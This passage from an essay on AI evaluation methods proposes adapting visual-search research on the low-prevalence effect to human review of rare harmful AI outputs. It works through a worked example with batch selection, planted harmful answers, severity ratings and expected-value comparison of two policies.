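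Changing the question worked much better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* compared two methods in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. In the usual method, people said whether a target was present. In the other, called similarity search, they picked the item most similar to a target. They had to pick an item in every display, even if it contained no target, so they couldn't fall into the habit of answering "no." People using the usual method missed far more targets when targets were rare, but the researchers detected no such effect with similarity search.

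After reviewers choose an item, they still have to judge whether it is harmful, which is difficult because most of the chosen items are harmless. Gillies and Kosovicheva, in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, asked people to pick the most T-like letter and then say whether it was a T. People were less likely to accept a true T when Ts were rare. Similarly, in videos of road traffic, people clicked on hazards equally well however common they were, but when hazards were rare, they more often said that a driver wouldn't need to respond.

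Reviewers can pick the worst output in a batch without deciding whether it is harmful. Suppose about three of 3,000 outputs from policy A are seriously harmful. Reviewers read the outputs in batches of ten and name the most worrying one in each batch, and an expert then examines the 300 they named. If the reviewers choose well, those 300 include about three seriously harmful outputs, so harm is ten times as common for the expert as for the reviewers. One in 100 is still rare, so the expert should probably rate how much damage each output could do instead of answering yes or no to whether it is harmful. It is unknown whether this would avoid the reluctance that Gillies and Kosovicheva found.

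### Separating the questions

A reviewer who gives a single verdict on two policies has to weigh a small difference in ordinary quality against a large difference in rare harm. It may be easier to judge the two separately. Reviewers rate ordinary answers and pick out the worst answer in each batch, and an expert rates its severity on a scale with no upper limit. Evaluators then count the harmful outputs, convert the count into a rate, and calculate each policy's expected value.

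This should lead to better decisions for several reasons. Written ratings don't depend on which outputs a reviewer remembers. An open-ended severity scale can record a loss of 10,000 points, which a scale from 1 to 10 would reduce to a loss of seven. Evaluators can also use a different sample for each question. And people usually give a rare outcome more weight when they read its probability than when they learn about it by sampling.

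That last tendency can go too far. Suppose policy C never does serious harm but gives dull answers with a mean quality of 5.0. Policy B is much better, with an expected value of 7.6. But if a manager reads that B does serious harm once in 100,000 outputs and gives this risk 30 times the weight it deserves, the penalty grows from 0.1 to 3 points, B seems to be worth 4.7, and the manager chooses C. Calculating the expected value avoids this mistake if the severity ratings are sound. Evaluators should fix those ratings before they know which policy produced which output, so that nobody can adjust them to favor a preferred result.

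In a possible comparison of A and B, reviewers rate 400 ordinary answers from each policy and read each policy's answers to 500 risky prompts. The example assumes, as before, that risky prompts make up 1% of real use and that all the serious harm occurs on them. The evaluators add 40 planted harmful answers and remove the policies' names. They then mix everything into batches of ten, so that any drift in the reviewers' standards affects both policies alike. If the expert confirms that the worst answer in a batch is harmful, the reviewer names the next worst.

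| Step | Policy A | Policy B | Where researchers have tested something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate ordinary answers | 8.0 | 7.7 | AI answers |
| Name the worst answer in each batch | 35 harmful answers found | None found | Letters, road videos |
| Check how many planted answers reviewers found | 28 of 40 (same reviewers) | 28 of 40 (same reviewers) | Letters, X-rays |
| Rate the severity of the harm | 10,000 points | 10,000 points | Prices people put on better AI answers |
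| Calculate the rate of harm in real use | 1 in 1,000 | Below about 1 in 12,000 | Arithmetic |
| Calculate expected value | −2.0 | At least 6.8 | Arithmetic |

The reviewers found 70% of the planted answers, so the 35 harmful answers they found from A suggest a true number of about 50 in 500. That is 10% of risky prompts and 0.1% of all prompts. B's figures are 95% limits that allow for the same miss rate. B would win even if the expert had rated the harm at 500 points. The review takes just under 60 hours, at a minute per answer and ten minutes for each one the expert examines. Reading enough random outputs to tell the two harm rates apart would take about 270 hours.

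The correction for misses is the most fragile part of the calculation because it assumes that real harm is as easy to find as planted harm. If A's worst failures are subtler than anything the evaluators planted, the true rate is higher than 1 in 1,000. The severity rating also has less evidence behind it than the table may suggest. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much a better answer was worth to them, which is different from asking an expert to put a value on a disaster.

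Apparently nobody has used AI outputs to test the full procedure or to compare it with a single overall verdict. The expert's rating of the outputs that reviewers name should be tested first. In the road videos, people found the hazards and then decided that they didn't matter, and an expert who has examined a hundred harmless outputs in a row could dismiss a harmful one in the same way.
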